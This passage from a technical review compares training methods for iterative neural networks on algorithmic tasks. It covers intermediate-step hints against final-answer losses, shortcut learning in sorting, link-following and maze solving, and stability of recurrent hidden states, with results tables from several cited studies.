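Here G is the hint readout. During training, the true hints replace g(t) about half the time. During testing, the network has only its own predictions, so one mistake can corrupt the steps that follow. Suppose a network predicts each new set of hints correctly with probability 0.99 and can't recover from a mistake. It would complete the 15 steps for a 16-number list without a mistake 86% of the time, but the 63 steps for a 64-number list only 53% of the time.

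Removing hints normally removes both the hint loss and the feedback g(t). In one of the benchmark's architectures, the pointer graph network, the pointers in the hints also determine which nodes exchange messages. Without hints, its nodes can't exchange messages on tasks that have no graph of their own, such as sorting. A difference in scores could then come from the hint loss, the feedback or the missing connections.

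### Networks without hints often scored higher

*Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) compares networks trained with and without hints on all 30 algorithms. On the larger test problems, a network that passes messages between all pairs of nodes averaged 60.0% without hints and 51.0% with them, and scored higher without hints on 22 of the 30 algorithms. The pointer graph network averaged 57.0% without hints and 52.3% with them, and scored higher without them on 20 algorithms. A graph attention network averaged 49.5% without hints and 44.7% with them, and scored higher without them on 16. Mahdavi and colleagues did not use hints in the rest of their work.

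They also warned that a high score on larger problems can be misleading. One of their networks scored 98.7% at finding bridges, the edges whose removal splits a graph. But most bridges in the test graphs lay on chains branching off a connected cluster, so a network might do well by recognising chains.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, made the no-hint network more like the hint-trained one. Their network still computes extra values at each step and feeds them into the next, but no loss compares these values with targets. They also removed each node's position from the input when the answer doesn't depend on position, and set the number of steps based on the size of the problem.

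For sorting and a few other tasks, they added a second loss that compares pairs of problems. The lists [5, 2, 4] and [9, 1, 3] have the same relative order, so every comparison between elements has the same result in both. This per-step loss trains the network to represent matching elements similarly, but it doesn't specify an answer or an algorithm.

The scores in the table are roughly the percentage of correct predictions on 64-node problems. Hint-ReLIC is a stronger hint-based method that trains the network to ignore parts of the problem that don't matter at the current step.

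| Task | Standard hints | Hint-ReLIC | Ordinary no-hint network | Modified no-hint network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 75.3 | 92.7 | 77.3 | 90.7 (98.7 with the extra loss) |
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 95.2 | 68.5 | 90.7 (98.7 with the extra loss) |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths from one node) | 93.4 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| Floyd–Warshall (shortest paths between all pairs) | 46.5 | 72.2 | 40.8 | 42.2 |

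Even without the extra loss, the modified network beat standard hint training on 14 of 18 tasks. That count includes four sorting tasks, which are the same task for a network without hints. Hint-ReLIC still beat the best version of the modified network on 10 of the 17 tasks where both have scores, so how a network used the hints evidently mattered a great deal.

Results on insertion sort improved from 77.3% to 90.7% without any hint loss. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried several step counts on sorting and found differences of less than two points, so most of the improvement probably came from the restored feedback or the removed positions. The earlier no-hint networks may therefore have been at a disadvantage in their comparisons, though they often won them.

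The newest comparison, *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026), uses a much stronger architecture that stores a vector for every ordered pair of nodes. To update the pair (i, k), the network combines the pairs (i, j) and (j, k) for every possible j. It averages 96.6% on CLRS-30, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier network in the paper's comparison. That average uses hint-trained networks for some algorithms and no-hint networks for others. On the 21 algorithms where both kinds ran, the scores average 93.1% without hints and 87.9% with them. On the other nine, the hint-trained version ran out of memory.

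Removing hints raised the score on binary search from 24.7% to 94.5% and on Floyd–Warshall from 64.2% to 96.2%. Hints helped on six algorithms. They helped most on depth-first search, which explores one branch of a graph to its end before trying the next, where the score was 100% with hints and 75.1% without. In a separate test of depth-first search on 160-node graphs, however, the network trained with hints scored 26.4% and the network trained without them scored 60.6%.

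Yu and colleagues warn that the two kinds of network differ in depth. Predicting hints takes so much memory that the networks trained with hints have 8 layers, while those trained without them have 32 to 80. The results therefore don't show that hints are inherently a disadvantage. The networks also differ in size, with about 20 million parameters at 8 layers and 73 million at 32. This growth implies that each layer has its own weights, so the no-hint networks appear closer to ordinary deep networks than to iterative ones.

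### Is sorting in parallel a shortcut?

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also looked at how their networks sorted 64-number lists, comparing the predicted pointers after each step with the network's final output. Almost all of the no-hint network's pointers matched its final output within the first few steps, which suggests that it was working on the whole list in parallel. The hint-trained network kept some of insertion sort's sequential order, but its hint predictions were poorly connected to its output. The two should agree by the end, because the last hint in insertion sort is the sorted list. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that the network may handle hint prediction as a separate task.

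A network can also settle early when it does train on hints. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the CLRS baseline on insertion sort and found that its output loss fell quickly while its hint loss barely moved. They also applied the final readout to earlier steps on 64 lists of 16 numbers. This fully sorted 13 lists after step 3, 32 after step 4 and 52 by step 10. Insertion sort itself finished none of these lists before step 14. The loss curves cover 1,000 training updates, compared with the benchmark's usual 10,000, so longer training might have fitted the hints better.

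Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this behaviour a shortcut. It differs from the early guessing that Chen found on graph reachability, where the network answered before the necessary information could arrive. In the sorting network, every position has access to all the numbers from the first step. There are about 21 trillion ways to order 16 numbers, so luck can't explain the sorted lists, and no loss rewarded early answers.

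The network can also sort correctly in parallel. Each number points to the largest number smaller than itself. In [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], for example, the 4 points to the 3. One round of messages is enough for a list of any length. Sorting 64 numbers this way takes 4,032 comparisons, while insertion sort takes about 1,070 on average, but the network can make all 4,032 at once. If the aim is a sorted list, this algorithm suits the network better than insertion sort.

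However, a network could sort short lists with a rule that fails on longer ones. The benchmark draws its numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, so neighbours in the sorted order are about 0.06 apart on average in a 16-number list but about 0.015 apart in a 64-number list. A network that learned to point to a number about 0.06 lower would do fairly well in training and badly on long lists. The readout makes such a rule easy to learn because it scores every pair of numbers.

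Some of the original benchmark results suggest that the readout can solve much of a task by itself. A network whose nodes never exchange messages averaged 39.6% on the four sorting tasks, while three architectures whose nodes do exchange messages averaged 11.8% to 15.5%.

The extra loss in Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's method trains the network to represent lists similarly if they have the same order but different gaps, which discourages it from relying on spacing. Adding this loss raised the score from 90.7% to 98.7%, so some of the earlier errors may have come from relying on spacing. Their no-hint network seems to have learned a mostly sound parallel method that still fails on some long lists. If errors were independent, a score of 98.7% would mean that only about 44% of 64-number lists were completely correct.

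The network that Mylonas and Spyropoulos examined is harder to classify, because they looked for early answers only at the training length. Its early method may or may not fail on longer lists or on numbers with different spacing. Either way, the method departs from insertion sort, which matters to a researcher who wants the network to execute that algorithm.

### Matching every hint can still leave a hidden error

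A network can fit all its hints and still fail on larger problems, so these departures need not come from poorly learned hints. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained networks on breadth-first search, which spreads outward from a starting node by one edge per step. The hint at each step is the set of nodes reached so far.

The 23 trained networks differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. Six failed on large graphs made of 64 tightly connected clusters in a chain, although all six reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs. After some correct steps, each of the six began to mark nodes as reached before the search could have reached them. One was exact until step 16 and had marked every node as reached by step 17.

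The hint for each node is a single yes or no, so it doesn't determine everything that the 128 numbers in the node's hidden state carry. In the failing networks, an input giving each node's number of neighbours gradually pushed the hidden state towards "reached". Almost all the training graphs were at most five edges deep and few had nodes with many neighbours, so this drift did no harm in training. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi repaired five of the six networks by resetting the hidden state every four steps, and all six by holding the neighbour-count input at a typical value. Adding 200 densely connected graphs to the training data also prevented the failures.

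They also tried truncating gradients by cutting the error signal after every step. None of those 23 networks failed in this way. The difference from six in 23 could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons, and truncation didn't prevent failures in two variants of the architecture.

### Discrete states can pin down the algorithm

A network that must choose from a few fixed states after every step has much less room for hidden drift. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) built such a network in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*. For breadth-first search, it needs only two node states and two edge states. Each node receives exactly one message per step. The network keeps edge weights and other numbers separate from the states and uses them only to choose between otherwise equal messages. During training, every step starts from the algorithm's true state, so the hints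 divide a long computation into one-step exercises.

The networks trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes, but they got every answer right on graphs of 1,600 nodes for all six algorithms in the experiment. At that size, a hint-trained pointer graph network got 98.5% of breadth-first-search pointers right but didn't solve any graph completely. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the discrete states from their architecture and kept the hints, the architecture did no better than the baselines.

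Discrete states also make it possible to verify the algorithm. Because there are only a few states and possible messages, one can check that the network moves to the correct next state for every combination. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did this for their trained networks, which guarantees correct execution on graphs of any size.

Without hints, the discrete networks never reached a perfect validation score on breadth-first search. The best of them used their states to label nodes by distance from the start, so a network with k states could label only k distances and failed on nodes further away. They learned this shortcut from a final-step loss. Training with hints avoided it because each node's target was "reached" or "not reached". Discrete networks are also hard to train without hints, so part of the failure may come from optimisation.

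Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted this approach to insertion sort. They put the numbers in a chain and let only neighbours swap. Six node states record which number the algorithm is placing, which number it is being compared with, and which comes next. Their targets include the individual leftward moves that the CLRS hints skip. At one comparison per step, a 16-number list takes about 75 steps on average and a 128-number list about 4,200. They trained the network only on 16-number lists. It sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers and matched the reference states throughout.

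This success required a lot of built-in knowledge. The network receives the result of each comparison as an input, so it never has to learn which of two numbers is larger. It also needed a third per-step loss, in addition to those on the states and the numbers. The next number in line can start moving only when the current one has reached its place, which may be far away in the chain, so a central node gathers information from the whole chain and broadcasts it to every number. The third loss trains this node to indicate whether the current insertion has finished. The network sorted every list with this loss, but without it sorted none, even at length 16.

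The central node had access to the same information in both cases, so the extra target changed what the network learned to do with that information. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) describes choosing the right hints as an important and non-trivial part of this kind of training, and here the score was 0% without one hint and 100% with it. The score counts only fully sorted lists, so the network at 0% may still have got most individual steps right. The experiment also kept the other two per-step losses in both cases, so it doesn't show how a final-step loss alone would do on the same chain.

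## Following links in a graph: grading each step on its own correct node

Following links is a simpler test of per-step losses than sorting or searching. Every step has one correct node, and a designer can grade the network on that node without feeding its predictions back in, whereas the CLRS benchmark feeds back its hint predictions. In the best-controlled experiment, networks graded on every node learned to follow one link per step, and they followed another link when run past the last graded step. The same networks also reached the final node when graded only on that node, but then stayed there.

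### One network, two losses

Wu and colleagues used graphs of ten nodes in which every node has one link out and one link in. The network reads the ten links and a starting node, and must name the node eight links further on. Its block has two transformer layers and runs for eight steps. Write f(v) for the node that v leads to and f^t(s) for the node t links after the start, s. The final-step loss is

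L = ℓ(a(8), f^8(s))

and the per-step loss is

L = ℓ(a(8), f^8(s)) + (1/7)·[ ℓ(a(1), f(s)) + ℓ(a(2), f^2(s)) + … + ℓ(a(7), f^7(s)) ]

The second loss gives each step its own target, so a network that follows one link per step can meet all of them. Using the final answer as the target at every step would have been riskier on these graphs. In a random graph of this kind, the start node is equally likely to lie on a cycle of any length from 1 to 10, and after eight links the walk is back at the start if that length is 1, 2, 4 or 8. A network could name the start node at step 1 and be right 40% of the time without following any links.

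Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of networks. Both networks in a pair started with the same weights and saw the same examples in the same order. They differed only in where the loss applies and in its total size, which is larger in the per-step version because that version adds terms without shrinking the first one. The optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels a constant rescaling of the gradient, so this difference in size probably matters little.

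The two groups of networks differed when the researchers ran a ninth step on new graphs. All five final-step networks still gave the eighth node, and all five per-step networks gave the ninth. The per-step result makes sense because a single rule, "follow one link", satisfies all eight targets. The final-step result is less obvious because training never ran a ninth step, so it never rewarded staying on the eighth node. Most likely, these networks reached the answer before step 8 and had to keep it until the loss applied.

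Twelve other final-step networks fit that explanation. Wu and colleagues trained them on requests for one to eight links and always graded them at step 8, so they had to hold the answers to short requests until then. On eight-link walks, the readouts of five networks moved one node per step, the pace described earlier. Those of two others moved steadily by two nodes per step, reached the answer at step 5 and held it. Another network's readout barely moved for five steps and then jumped seven nodes at once. Networks with only six steps for the same eight links had to average more than one link per step, and one of them moved two nodes on some steps and one on others. These patterns are the most common readouts across many graphs. Training never fitted the readout to the early states, so the seven-node jump may reflect what the readout can decode more than what the network computed.

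### Steering the two kinds of network

To find out which moves each block could make, Wu and colleagues froze the ten paired networks and fitted small linear maps to their hidden states. This is the adjustable layer from their steering experiments, now used to compare losses. The map has the form

J(h) = h·(D + AB) + b

where D rescales each of the 256 numbers at a position, AB mixes them through a bottleneck of 48, and b is a constant. The researchers applied the map once, after step 8, and then ran the frozen block for one more step. They fitted separate maps for staying at the current node, advancing one node and advancing two. The figures are average accuracies on new graphs.

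| | Final-step loss | Per-step loss |
|---|---|---|
| No map: stays at the eighth node | 100% | 0% |
| No map: advances one node | 0% | 100% |
| Map fitted to stay | 100% | 100% |
| Map fitted to advance one node | 66.5% | 100% |
| Map fitted to advance two nodes | 50.5% | 13.2% |

The one-node comparison is less informative than it seems, because per-step networks already advance one node without help and the map starts out changing nothing, so it had nothing to learn. The two-node comparison is more informative because neither kind of network advances two nodes without help. The final-step network did better in all five pairs, and the weakest final-step network (29%) beat the strongest per-step network (21%).

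Wu and colleagues conclude that the map selects among computations the block has already learned. Moving two nodes in one step takes two consecutive lookups, which is about as many as a two-layer block can do. The final-step loss allows a network to use both layers this way, while the per-step loss penalises any step that lands past its own correct node. So the per-step loss seems to teach one reliable operation, and the final-step loss a looser mixture of operations. But the evidence covers only one family of maps, and a different intervention might produce a two-node move in networks trained with the per-step loss.

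They ran a similar comparison on Ouro, a pretrained looped language model with 2.6 billion parameters. The prompt lists 24 words that form twelve pairs of opposites. Each move deletes the leftmost adjacent pair of opposites, and the task is to identify the pair deleted at a given move. In "wet fast slow dry", the first move deletes "fast slow" and the second deletes "wet dry".

Both versions of the model were trained on the first four deletions, using four steps. The per-step version was always asked for four deletions, and its loss at each step was based on the pair deleted at that move. The final-step version was asked for one particular deletion and had a loss only at step 4. The per-step version learned to make one deletion per step, while the final-step version had 255 of 256 answers right by step 3. On deletions 5 to 8, neither version got any answers right without help. After the researchers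 fitted a map to each version, still using four steps, the final-step version scored 98.0% and the per-step version 7.8%.

The design favours the final-step version. Reaching the eighth deletion in four steps requires two deletions per step, so the per-step version had to delete faster than it was trained to. It had also never been trained to pick out a requested deletion number, because its training requests were always for the fourth. Running it for eight steps would have better tested whether it could keep deleting. The comparison also used only one model of each kind, so part of the gap could be chance.

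### A fitted map does not make a network extrapolate

The map's own training included deletions 5 to 8, so the 98.0% is not evidence of unaided extrapolation. Wu and colleagues tested maps beyond their training range on twelve final-step networks for eight-node graphs, using maps fitted to keep the walk going through step 16. On graphs that form a single cycle, accuracy was 97.4% over steps 9 to 16 and 35.1% over steps 17 to 32, which are beyond the fitted range. Without a map it was 12.5%, the same as staying on one node, because a walk around an eight-node cycle returns to each node every eighth step.

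A per-step loss doesn't guarantee extrapolation either. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network to apply a series of relations to a starting entity, with the correct intermediate entity as the target at each step. There were 64 entities, and training used at most three relations. With 4 to 16 relations, the network was right 2.5% of the time, against 1.6% for random guessing. A map fitted on those lengths raised accuracy to 99.9%, but accuracy fell back to chance by lengths 25 to 32. The network had to find the next relation in the list as well as apply it, so it may have learned each relation but failed to keep track of its position in the list. Three steps may also be too few for a network to learn a rule it can repeat indefinitely.

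### Learning the steps from the final answer alone

Some of Wu and colleagues' final-step networks moved one node at a time, although no loss required it. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) investigated whether sharing weights between steps encourages this. Each graph is a single cycle of 16 nodes with its links listed in shuffled order, and the network must name the node a given number of links (1 to 15) from the start. Training begins with one-link questions and gradually adds longer ones. The loss applies only to the final layer's output and never uses an intermediate node as the target.

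The main comparison is between a four-layer block that runs eight times and an ordinary transformer with 32 separate layers. Both perform the same number of layer computations, but the ordinary network has eight times as many parameters. The table shows how many training runs reached at least 80% accuracy at every walk length.

| Learning rate and loss | Shared block, 4 layers × 8 steps | 32 separate layers |
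|---|---|---|
| 0.001, final output only | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003, final output only | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001, final output only | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.001, with losses after layers 8, 16 and 24 | not run | 2 of 5 |

Sharing weights made the task learnable over a wider range of learning rates, but the ordinary network still solved it in four of five runs at the middle rate. The shared networks also had a different initialisation and a vector identifying each step, so weight sharing may not explain the whole difference. Three of four runs succeeded without the step vector, so the vector is probably not the main cause. With 32 nodes, where walks can't be shortened by going backwards, the advantage was less consistent. One of the three shared networks could follow walks of up to six links, while the other two reached zero links and one link. The ordinary networks never got past one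 link.

The extra losses in the last row of the table are repeated-answer targets, because they compare the output after layers 8, 16 and 24 with the same final answer. In Chen's graph experiment such targets taught the network to guess, but here they seem to have helped. The network has little to guess from in a cycle, because every node has one link in and one out. Many of the training walks are also short enough for the early layers to finish. Both differences fit the idea that a premature target does most harm when the data contain a clue that predicts the answer. Two successes in five against none is thin evidence, though, and this network doesn't share its weights.

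### Evidence that the network uses the intermediate nodes

Sesodia and colleagues looked for the intermediate nodes with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular node, such as the third on the walk, from the hidden state after a given layer. They compared each probe's accuracy with that of a probe trained on shuffled labels, which measures what a probe can achieve without real information, and counted a node as readable if the real probe's accuracy was at least 0.5 higher.

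On a four-link walk, the four nodes became readable after layers 8, 11, 15 and 16 in one shared network trained with the extra losses. In an ordinary network that had solved the task, none was readable until layer 26, and then all four appeared, also in order, by layer 30.

The shared networks moved fewer nodes per step when they had more steps available. On eight-link walks, two of the three networks examined with 16 steps moved about one node per step and finished by step 12, while networks with four steps moved several nodes per step. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar relation between pace and the number of training steps on a different task. A final-step loss can therefore produce stepwise computation without each network step matching one step of the algorithm.

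The probes also helped to rule out a backward shortcut. On a 16-node cycle, going forward 12 links leads to the same node as going back four. In the network that Sesodia and colleagues tested for this, the probes could read all 12 forward nodes but mostly couldn't read the nodes on the backward route, so the network followed the links forward even though the backward route was shorter.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the hidden state. They ran two questions about the same cycle with different starting nodes, and partway through they copied part of the first run's state into the second. If the copied part determines where the walk goes next, the second run should give the first run's answer. On six-link walks, it always did in two of three networks when the state was copied after step 2, and in the third when it was copied after step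 6.

This is good evidence that the answer depends on the copied state, but it doesn't show that the remaining steps look up each link as they reach it. Both runs used the same cycle, so the copied state could have carried information about the route ahead. Copying between different cycles is a harder test. A network that stores only its current node and the distance left should finish the walk along the second cycle, at a node that usually matches neither original answer. Only one of five networks gave that node more often than chance, and that network gave it at most 19% of the time. Wu and colleagues had more success transferring attention patterns between different graphs, but they chose networks with suitable readouts and used a fitted map in both runs.

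Sesodia and colleagues also stopped the network early and applied its own readout, as Wu and colleagues had done. For each number of steps, the readout gave successive intermediate nodes in only one network. In the others it gave only the final answer, even where probes could find the intermediate nodes. Some of the irregular readouts in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from networks that were moving steadily.

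### Removing the step labels

A network that learned to follow links by training on a separate target for each step might stop following them once those targets are removed. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with 24 layers. The paper's method turns the middle 12 layers into a block that can run repeatedly, and feeds the output of the first six layers back in at each later step. Running the block once keeps the original order of computation.

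The model trains on the name-passing problem with Ben, Max, Eve and Kai. At first each step has its own target, but for the last 1,000 updates the loss applies only to the final name. Two versions of the model were trained this way. In one, training updated all the weights in the block, about 180 million including the connections that close the loop. In the other, the pretrained weights stayed fixed and training updated only about 6 million added weights.

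| After 1,000 updates on final answers only | Whole block trained | Small added weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name at each step up to the answer | 625 of 640 | 636 of 640 |
| Next correct name when run past the answer | 357 of 384 | 380 of 384 |
| Repeats the answer when run past it | 1 of 384 | 0 of 384 |

The model clearly still had its stepwise mechanism, because when it ran past the requested name, it nearly always followed another link. But this test may have been fairly short. The totals exactly match 64 problems at each of four depths with no run going beyond step 4, although the paper's worked example continues to step 8. If the runs did stop at step 4, the model had already practised those steps on longer chains.

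Two features of the training make the survival less surprising. By the time the labels went, the model was already answering nearly everything correctly, so the loss gave it little reason to change. And removing the labels probably did not remove the incentive to take one step at a time. The model doesn't hold its answers, so training must have graded a one-link problem at step 1, a two-link problem at step 2 and so on. Let p(n) be the share of problems with n links. If the network ignores the number of links in the request, its average loss is

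p(1)·ℓ(a(1), f(s)) + p(2)·ℓ(a(2), f^2(s)) + … + p(N)·ℓ(a(N), f^N(s))

where N is the longest chain. This is a per-step loss with step-specific targets, spread over different problems. The model's habit of passing the requested name suggests that it does largely ignore the number. Wu and colleagues' final-step networks had no such incentive, since they answered every request at step 8.

The experiment can't show whether the per-step labels were needed, because no version was trained only on final answers from the start. A fairer test of persistence would also grade every chain at the same late step once the labels are gone. Training would then favor a model that changes its pace or holds its answer until that step.

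Working step by step creates a practical problem, because something outside the block has to decide when to stop. A version trained on chains of up to 12 links was 98.8% accurate when the experimenter chose the right step, but a component trained to choose the step picked correctly on only 9.1% of problems. The operation also depended on the wording of the task. Before any training on other wordings, the whole-block model scored 17.4% on problems about people passing on a token and 20.3% on problems about people's contacts. After such training, it scored 86.0% and 79.0%.

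### How far a network can follow links

Even with step-specific targets, the retrofitted model could not follow links indefinitely. The study measured its reach as the depth at which accuracy falls below about 71%. A model trained on chains of up to 4 links reached 5.75 links, and one trained on up to 12 reached 17.9. Across four training ranges, the reach was 1.44 to 1.50 times the longest training chain. Accuracy fell quickly past that point. The model trained on up to 12 links scored 70.3% at 18 links and 10.9% at 22.

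Small errors in the hidden state could explain this limit. The loss measures whether the readout gives the right name, but it doesn't fix the size of the numbers in the state. If each step made them 2% larger, they would be 17% larger after eight steps and more than three times as large after 64. In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this by rescaling the state after every step to its size after step 1. They used the same kind of name-passing task and a similar conversion of Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on chains of up to 8 links and tested on up to 64. Reach here means the first tested length at which accuracy falls below the midpoint between chance and 100%, divided by the longest training length.

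| Target | Number of training steps | State rescaled? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer at every step | random | yes | 1.45 |
| Correct name at each step | matched to the chain | no | 1.78 |
| Correct name at each step | matched to the chain | yes | 6.0 |
| Correct name at each step, then hold the answer | random | yes | at least 8 |

The first and last rows differ only in the target, which makes them the clearest comparison so far between repeated-answer and step-specific targets on this task. Changing the target raised the reach from 1.45 to at least 8, and accuracy was still 94% at 64 links. The middle rows differ only in rescaling, which raised the reach from 1.78 to 6.0. Following many links required both step-specific targets and a stable state. Wang and colleagues did not test a loss on only the final step of this task, so these results don't show whether grading every correct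 name works better than grading only the last one.

They did test that version on Chen's graph-reachability task, training on paths of up to five edges. Without rescaling, and with the number of steps matched to the problem, the reach was 3.3 with a final-step loss and 3.45 with step-specific targets. If the target at each step was whether a path exists with no more edges than steps taken so far, this is the comparison missing from Chen's experiment, and grading every step didn't reduce the reach. Grading every step on the final answer gave a reach of 2.4, but that version also used random depths and rescaling. With those same two settings, the step-specific version did worse, giving the more common answer to every question. The targets that let a network follow a single chain for 64 links evidently don't work as well for a search with many branches.

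## Prefix sums and mazes: the case for grading every step

On graph reachability, a loss on early answers taught networks to guess and shortened their reach. Much of the evidence in favor of per-step losses comes from prefix sums and mazes, including a 2026 training method that grades every step and improves both accuracy and speed. However, older experiments on prefix sums tried three losses that cover early steps, and networks trained with two of them extrapolated no better than those trained with a final-step loss.

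### Small problems in training, large ones in testing

Both tasks come from a set of tests in which a network trains on small problems and is then tested on larger ones, with more steps to solve them. In the prefix-sum task, the input is a string of bits, and each output bit is 1 if the number of 1s up to and including that position is odd. The input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 gives the output 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. In the maze task, the input is a picture of a maze with its start and end marked, and the network must label every pixel as on or off the path between them.

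Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained networks on 32-bit strings and 9×9 mazes, using at most 30 steps, and tested them on 512-bit strings and 59×59 mazes. They also used chess puzzles, in which the network has to find the best move. The test puzzles were harder than the training puzzles but no bigger.

These networks are convolutional, so each layer combines a position with its neighbours. In the best version, each step has five layers, and there are four more in total before and after the loop. If each layer reaches one position in either direction, an output after t steps can depend on inputs up to 5t + 4 positions away. The last bit of a 512-bit answer depends on the first input bit, 511 positions away, so this design needs at least 102 steps. An ordinary network as deep as a 30-step run scored 0% on these strings, but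 it was too shallow for its last output bit to depend on the first input bit.

### Overthinking and two remedies

Earlier iterative networks often solved a problem and then lost the answer when they kept running, which Bansal and colleagues call overthinking. The older design's accuracy on 48-bit strings peaked at 94.6% after 42 steps and then declined, and its accuracy on chess puzzles fell substantially after about 70 steps.

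The first remedy, recall, gives the block the original problem x at every step. The update becomes h(t+1) = F(h(t), x) instead of h(t+1) = F(h(t)), so the network can recover information that its hidden state has lost or distorted.

The second remedy, progressive training, changes the loss. Let m be the largest number of steps in training. For each batch, the procedure is:

1. Draw n at random from 0 to m − 1 and run n steps without tracking gradients.
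2. Draw k at random from 1 to m − n, run k more steps with gradients, and compute the loss after step n + k.
3. Run the network again from the start for all m steps and compute the loss on its last answer.
4. Update the weights using L = (1 − α)·ℓ(a(m), y) + α·ℓ(a(n+k), y).

If n is 12 and k is 7, for example, the network runs 12 steps, treats the result as a new starting point, and learns to reach the solution in 7 more. This trains it to improve partial solutions, including flawed ones. It also discourages the network from counting steps and learning behavior that works only at, say, step 5.

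The table shows the best average accuracy at any number of steps, leaving out networks that scored below 99% in training. A prefix sum or maze counts as solved only if the whole output is right.

| | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Progressive training only | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Recall only | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
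| Both | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

Recall produced most of the improvement on strings and mazes. Progressive training then made the maze networks more accurate and much more consistent, cutting the reported spread from about 15 points to less than 1. On chess, either recall or progressive training alone gave most of the gain, but only the two together kept accuracy from falling over long runs.

With both remedies, a network solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. The largest maze it solved was 801×801, which took 20,000 steps. Earlier networks trained on 9×9 mazes had solved mazes up to 13×13.

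The loss also affected how fast the networks worked. With recall and a final-step loss, accuracy on 512-bit strings peaked at step 466, or about 1.1 bits per step, which is close to the pace needed to spread 32 bits over the 30 training steps. With progressive training, it peaked at step 237, or about 2.2 bits per step. Applying the loss only at step 30 seems to have taught the network to use all 30 steps, but the procedure it learned still worked when repeated hundreds of times.

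### What the maze network learned

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) examines the best maze network from these experiments. The network solved all of the paper's test mazes up to 99×99 when it ran for 3,000 steps. Its outputs matched those of dead-end filling, a simple algorithm, on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes. Dead-end filling repeatedly blocks off every cell that has only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the end, until nothing changes. This leaves only the path if the maze has no loops, but any loops stay too, and the network made the same mistake.

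Testing on larger mazes had not revealed another weakness. In the training mazes, the start always had exactly one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed several, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved them. The network therefore relied partly on a feature of its training mazes, which is a shortcut in the sense used earlier. Grading early steps is an unlikely cause, since the best maze recipe used α = 0.01, which put about 99% of the loss weight on step 30.

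### Why the network needs the problem at every step

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, offers a mathematical explanation of why recall matters so much. Suppose that a network settles into a state h* that further steps don't change, known as a fixed point. Without recall, this state satisfies

F(h*) = h*

The problem x does not appear in this equation. There are also as many equations as unknowns, so for almost any choice of weights the solutions are isolated points, and the weights alone determine where they are. The problem sets the network's starting state, so all it can do is determine which of these points the network ends up at. With recall, the equation is

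F(h*, x) = h*

and its solution can move smoothly as x changes.

A hidden state with one number illustrates the difference. Without recall, the state starts at x and the update might be h(t+1) = 0.5·h(t) + 1. The state then approaches 2 whatever x is, and after 30 steps a change of 1 in x changes the state by about a billionth. With recall, the update might be h(t+1) = 0.5·h(t) + x, which is also stable, but the state approaches 2x and so still depends on the problem.

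Labovich tested this by training one-layer transformers with 30 steps of progressive training, then running them for 500 steps. Some networks without recall solved 95.0% of new 32-bit strings on average, but none solved any 512-bit strings. A longer string has a larger hidden state, so the fixed points the network learned to choose between at 32 bits mostly don't carry over. The best design with recall solved 99.9%.

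Recall isn't enough by itself. One design with recall averaged 98.7% at 32 bits and 0% at 512. The network also has to be stable, which means that small errors in the state shrink from step to step. Rescaling the state at the end of each step helps, as it did when Wang and colleagues trained networks to follow links. In one of Labovich's Sudoku networks, the slowest-fading small errors shrank to 96% of their size with each step. When Labovich removed the rescaling from the calculation, the same errors grew 5.6-fold. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) uses Lipschitz constraints to promote stability by limiting how much a step can enlarge the difference between two states.

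Bansal and colleagues' interventions support this account. After a network had run for 50 steps on one maze, they replaced its hidden state with one from a different maze. Networks with recall went back to solving the maze in their input, while networks without recall never recovered. In the prefix-sum experiments, they flipped one input bit after the network had finished. The network corrected its answer, and it took steadily less time the later the flipped bit was in the string, as one would expect if corrections travel along the string.

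But the theory only describes what happens near a fixed point. It doesn't guarantee that a run will get there, or that the answer there is right. A network can also keep a correct answer without settling, as Knutson and colleagues found in runs where the maze network's state alternated between two points or between two loops of states. Labovich trained every network with the same progressive loss, so the results support recall but don't favour one loss over another.

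### The argument against grading only the last step

Recall keeps the problem available, but it doesn't constrain the intermediate states. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Designing Training Objectives for Iterative Reasoning Agents*, Truong, Chang and colleagues argue that leaving these states unconstrained is a mistake. They see two faults in a final-step loss.

One fault, according to Truong and colleagues, is that the error signal is noisy in size and unreliable in direction by the time it reaches the early steps.

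They also object that a final-step loss leaves the intermediate states unconstrained. Every route to the right answer at step 30 has the same loss, so the network can learn a procedure that works only when run for exactly 30 steps. For example, it might gather information for 29 steps and convert it into an answer on the last one. A 31st step would then apply the conversion again, this time to the finished answer.

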